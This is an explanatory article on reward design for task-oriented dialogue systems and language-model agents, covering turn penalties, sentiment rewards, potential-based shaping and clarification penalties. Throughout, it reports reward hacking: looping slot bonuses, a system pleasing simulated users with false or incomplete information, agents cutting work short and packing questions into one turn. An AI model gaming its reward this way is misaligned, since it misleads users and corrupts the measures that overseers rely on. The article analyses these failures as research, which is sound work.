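Example dialogues don't change the reward, so a question the user has already answered still loses one point, the same as a useful question. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) added penalties for repeated questions and for signs of annoyance. Its simulated bus-information system had to obtain a departure place, a destination and a time within 15 turns, then look up a bus. The baseline reward was 20 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each turn that resulted in neither.

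### One dialogue under two rewards

In one of the examples, the user first gives the departure place. The table shows the scores for the rest of that dialogue under the baseline and under a version with the new penalties.

| What the system does | Baseline | With new penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the destination | −1 | −1 |
| Asks for the destination again | −1 | −4.01 |
| Asks for the departure place, already given | −1 | −2.5 |
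| Asks for the time | −1 | −1 |
| Looks up the bus | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 16 | 11.49 |

The second question about the destination draws the reply "You already knew that!" and loses 4.01 points, a figure based on how real callers had reacted. Shi and Yu searched 413 recorded calls for moments at which the system had asked the same things equally often, and picked one at random. A classifier then used signs such as interruptions and button presses to estimate how likely the caller was to feel negative, neutral or positive. The reward for the turn was

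−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive).

If the chance of a positive feeling was close to zero, −4.01 means the caller was about 75% likely to be annoyed. The question about the departure place was also a repeat, but the recordings had no matching moment, so it lost a flat 2.5 points. Other turns without a match lost the usual point.

Without the two repeats, the dialogue would score 18 under either reward. The repeats lower the score by 2 points under the baseline and 6.5 under the new version. The gap was smaller in training because a discount factor of 0.9 cut the success reward by a tenth for each turn of delay. With the discount, the repeats lower the score by 4.6 points under the baseline and 8.5 under the new version.

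The last line earns the full 20 points even though the system tells the user that no bus matches the request. The same accurate answer counted as a failure in the cinema-booking task.

### Small gains from several versions

Shi and Yu compared four rewards, testing each policy on simulated users after every 200 training dialogues. The success rates are averages over the tests after the first 10,000 training dialogues.

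| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, with a random caller's reaction where nothing matched | 93.8% |
| Sentiment, with the repetition penalty where nothing matched | 94.1% |
| The same, minus 1 point for each interruption | 94.3% |

All three new versions also shortened the dialogues. The last one learned faster: after about 5,000 dialogues, its success rate was 60%, compared with 55% for the baseline.

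The second row casts doubt on whether the system was learning mainly from users' annoyance. Matches covered only 36% of turns, and most other turns received the reaction of a random caller at a random moment. Such a reaction contains no information about which question was irritating, yet this version achieved most of the gain. This version may have worked partly by increasing the turn penalty. Of the 517 caller turns that the researchers labelled by hand, 49% were negative, 49% neutral and 2% positive, which averages −2.7 points under the sentiment formula. A baseline with a turn penalty of 2 or 3 would have tested this explanation, but the researchers did not report one.

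The repetition penalty also applies to necessary repeats. The simulated user's answer turned into noise 10% of the time, so about 27% of dialogues needed at least one question twice. Raising the penalty from 2.5 to 5 points made little difference to success, but at 10 points success fell sharply. Shi and Yu suggest that the policy then gave too much weight to repetition and too little to the sentiment samples. One necessary repeat would still have been worthwhile, since success was worth 30 points more than failure, so the larger penalty probably interfered with learning. An untrained policy repeats itself constantly, and the resulting penalties can hide the benefit of finishing the task.

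*Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) trained agents to gather information by asking questions, and tested a similar penalty for stalled questioning. When stalling ended the dialogue, agents trained without the penalty failed to learn the task. When stalling didn't end the dialogue, the penalty made agents too cautious, and they did better without it.

The sentiment term could also have been exploited. If the classifier detects no annoyance, a turn gains points whenever the chance of a positive feeling exceeds one in eleven, so a policy that could please users could earn more by prolonging the dialogue. This system had no obvious way to please them, and callers so rarely sounded pleased that its dialogues became shorter instead. The interruption penalty is also questionable, because the people who tried ELVIS's learned policy interrupted more often and were more satisfied.

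Penalizing one kind of question may also push a policy towards another, as when the ticket-booking system, penalized for premature confirmations, began to ask for cities again. A more general approach is to penalize any question that brings no new information, as *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) does for a language-model assistant. A question that elicits new information gets a bonus, up to a cap, while one that elicits none scores the average for that point in the conversation minus the turn penalty. Repeating a question could still earn a bonus if a bad line had garbled the first answer. The rule would have done little to improve the COMMUNICATOR policy, whose repeated questions came from gaps in the recordings.

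### A bonus that cancels out

Shi and Yu wanted their penalties to change which policy was best. A designer who only wants faster learning needs an addition that leaves the best policy alone, and Ng, Harada and Russell worked out its form in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

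γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based reward shaping.

Suppose the potential is 5 points for each filled slot and drops to zero when the dialogue ends. The table compares this with a plain bonus of 5 points every time a slot is filled. In the three-turn dialogue, the system obtains a departure city, discards it and asks for it again, and then the caller hangs up. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

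| Event | Filled slots afterwards | Plain bonus | Shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system asks for the city and gets it | 1 | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| The system clears the slot | 0 | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| The system asks again and gets the city | 1 | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| The caller hangs up | – | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Total | | 10 | 0 |

With a turn penalty of 1, the plain bonus gives this useless dialogue a return of 7. Each further round of clearing and asking takes two turns and adds 3 points. If the simulated caller never lost patience, the best policy would repeat this loop until just before the turn limit and then book the flight, so its success rate would look excellent.

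Under shaping, the same dialogue has a return of −3, which is just the turn penalties. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a dialogue of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(first state) remains. This term is the same for every policy, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this result is commonly misread. Single steps in a loop can still earn positive bonuses, as in the third row of the table, because only the discounted sum is fixed.

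The cancellation depends on the potential dropping to zero when the caller hangs up. Otherwise, the dialogue would keep 5 points for its filled slot. *EvIL* (2024), which shapes rewards in episodes of fixed length, uses the last step to return the potential to its starting value.

Giving the plain bonus only once per slot would stop the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action scores best. In the example, asking a caller with no preference to name an airline would add 4 points to the return.

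Even a shaped bonus can mislead a learner for a while. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines an agent navigating to a goal, with a potential Φ that becomes more negative with distance from the goal. Because of the discount, γΦ − Φ is positive when Φ is negative, so the agent earns a little for standing still, and more the further it is from the goal. The best policy is unaffected, but the paper predicts more deaths early in training. A plain bonus for moving closer would be worse, because the agent could earn about as much by stepping back and forth between two squares as by reaching the goal.

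### Shaping with a network's estimates

A good potential for a dialogue system is hard to write by hand, because the value of a filled slot depends on what else the system knows. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* instead trained a neural network on 18,000 simulated restaurant dialogues to predict each dialogue's return under the usual Cambridge reward. The network produced one number per turn and was trained to make these numbers add up to the return. Each turn's number then served as the potential.

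The network didn't need to know what the user wanted, so it could also work with real people. In simulation, policies trained with it learned faster over the first 1,000 dialogues than policies without shaping or policies with a handwritten potential that needed the user's goal. The researchers then trained policies from scratch on 400 dialogues with paid online users. The shaped policies again improved faster in the early phase, when a poor policy wastes users' time. The curves average only three policies of each kind, so the result with people is less certain than the simulation result.

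Shaping can't repair bad weights. If hanging up has the best return, a shaped learner will in the end hang up too.

A later system rewarded slots without this safeguard. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, trained language models on recorded conversations, with a reward for what the model wrote down about the user's wishes:

share of correct values × exp(−α × share of missing values).

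Here α sets how strongly missing values count. Neither factor falls when the model adds a wrong value, so a model that wrote down every possible value would get the highest possible score. Du and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and a further penalty kept the model close to its original version, trained by imitation. On MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations on travel and restaurants, their larger model met all the user's requests in 92.4% of dialogues, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier system.

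### A reward for the user's mood

LUSTER, a language-model system for the same kind of task, takes up Shi and Yu's idea on a larger scale. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, first trained it to imitate human operators, then applied two rewards:

- **Emotion.** At each turn, the system samples six possible responses. A simulated user reacts to each one, and the reaction counts as +1, 0 or −1. The reward is how far a response is above or below the average of the six, in standard deviations.
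- **Task.** A dialogue earns 80 points for success or −40 for failure, and loses 1 point for each earlier turn. A second set of networks estimates how much each response raises or lowers the expected total.

The combined reward is the emotion reward plus 0.1 times the task estimate. A response that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points gains 12 points on the task scale, which adds 1.2 to the combined reward, slightly more than one standard deviation of the emotion reward. An extra turn lowers the combined reward by only about 0.1, so a slightly more pleasing response can outweigh several wasted turns.

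Feng and colleagues tested each reward separately, starting from two language models and using 3,000 simulated dialogues per system. Sentiment is the simulated user's average mood, from −1 to 1. Errors are facts that the system either meant to state but left out, or stated without basis.

| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
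| Imitation only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| With emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| With task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| With both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the Llama model, the emotion reward alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Success dropped by 5.7 percentage points, which is more than four standard errors and so unlikely to be chance. The researchers suggest that the system could please the user with false or incomplete information. The added term created this new exploit because it measures only one turn ahead, so a cheerful message about a train that doesn't exist can score well before the user finds out.

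Adding the task reward to the emotion reward limited this. It is less clear whether the emotion reward helped with the task. Adding it to the task reward raised success by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi, both within one standard error, and slightly lowered sentiment with Phi.

Paid online users also tried the full system and a version without emotion labels or rewards. They judged 90.9% of tasks complete with the full system and 87.8% with the plain version, and rated their own mood 4.22 and 4.05 out of 5. Each version received about 100 ratings, so these differences could be due to chance.

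The change in behaviour was larger. The full system asked for clarification in 72.7% of dialogues, compared with 53.1% for the plain version, and ended warmly in 22.2%, compared with 10.2%. Much of the extra clarification was probably useful, since the paid users typed very short requests, such as "Train". But in one dialogue, after the user already had everything and said "ok cool thanks!", the system asked for the day, the departure place and the destination. One example can't show that the emotion reward caused this, but a turn penalty of 0.1 would do little to prevent it.

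### Agents that stop too soon

Designers of language-model agents still use length penalties, which can make agents stop work too early. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) trained agents to answer hard search questions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent took 5.41 turns on average and answered 29.5% of questions correctly. With a length penalty, it took 14% fewer turns (4.66), but its accuracy fell to 22.6%, a loss of 23% of its correct answers. Another training method in the same comparison reached 29.6% with 4.93 turns, so some turns were unnecessary, but the penalty evidently cut useful ones too.

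An agent can also find this shortcut without a length penalty. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that navigates screens and must end each task with a "complete" action. Early in training, its output became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The researchers attribute this to the combination of a reward that depended mainly on the final turn and a wide choice of actions. To fix it, they reduced the variety of actions, much as the designers of NJFun had done.

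In tutoring, a turn penalty corrected the opposite fault, lessons that ran too long. *PEARL* (2026) first trained a language-model tutor on the quality of its teaching, which raised its score but lengthened lessons from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After further changes to the training, adding a penalty on the number of turns shortened lessons from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The overall score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, though the tutor became somewhat worse at guiding students and adapting to them. These figures come from the project's own scoring model, so they don't show whether students learned as much.

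### A price or a budget for questions

An assistant that gets an ambiguous request can ask what the user means, guess, or answer several interpretations at once. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant with the reward

accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the answer,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. They varied α and β during training and told the assistant their values. When α rose from 0 to 2 and then to 20, the share of conversations with a clarifying question fell from 54.8% to 42.7% and then to 18.3%.

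Asking is worthwhile if it improves expected accuracy by more than the penalty α. On ambiguous questions about financial tables, an untrained model gained about 10 points by always asking, so an α of 2 favours asking on average and an α of 20 favours guessing. At the higher penalty, a model that skips clarification is doing what the designer requested, and this is a fault only if users mind a question less than the penalty implies. The penalty on words discourages the model from avoiding the question penalty by listing every interpretation.

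Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, let the designer set a budget, the average number of questions allowed per problem, instead of fixing the penalty for each question. Their programming assistant received problem descriptions with missing, vague or contradictory parts, and could ask a simulated user about them. During training, the penalty for asking rose while the assistant exceeded the budget and fell while it stayed below.

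Before training, the assistant asked 0.86 questions per problem, and its code passed 69.0% of the tests. With a budget of 0.75, two separately trained versions asked 0.72 and 0.78 questions and passed 6 to 7 percentage points more tests. With a budget of 0.5, the assistant asked about half as many questions as before training, with no significant change in its results. Budgets of 0.25 and zero made the results worse than before training. Some of the gains came from better code rather than better questions, since versions with budgets too loose to limit their questions also improved.

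The flight-booking policies of Schatzmann and colleagues had reduced their turn penalty by putting several questions in one message. The researchers expected this exploit and blocked it by counting separate questions instead of turns.

### Rewards for asking

Some researchers reward good questions instead of penalizing all of them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, gave a language model a base score for a correct answer, plus a bonus if it had asked for clarification along the way. The bonus is

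base score × (5 − n)/4 × helpfulness,

where n is the number of clarifying turns, with a maximum of five, and another language model rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't profit from asking pleasant questions and then failing, as LUSTER could with its emotion reward alone.

A different weakness of the formula is that a correct answer after one helpful question earns up to twice as much as one without a question, even if the request was already clear. Only the helpfulness rating discourages unnecessary questions. In the tests, users' opening requests were deliberately vague, so asking was usually right. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 9.7% to 32.7% with this reward. On document editing, the model averaged exactly one interaction turn, the number that maximises the bonus.

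In another project, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained a model on customer-service tasks, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for missing details. Afterwards, the model asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added one penalty for unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and another for withholding content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. They weighted each penalty according to how often its detector agreed with human judges, and the model then asked unnecessary questions less often.
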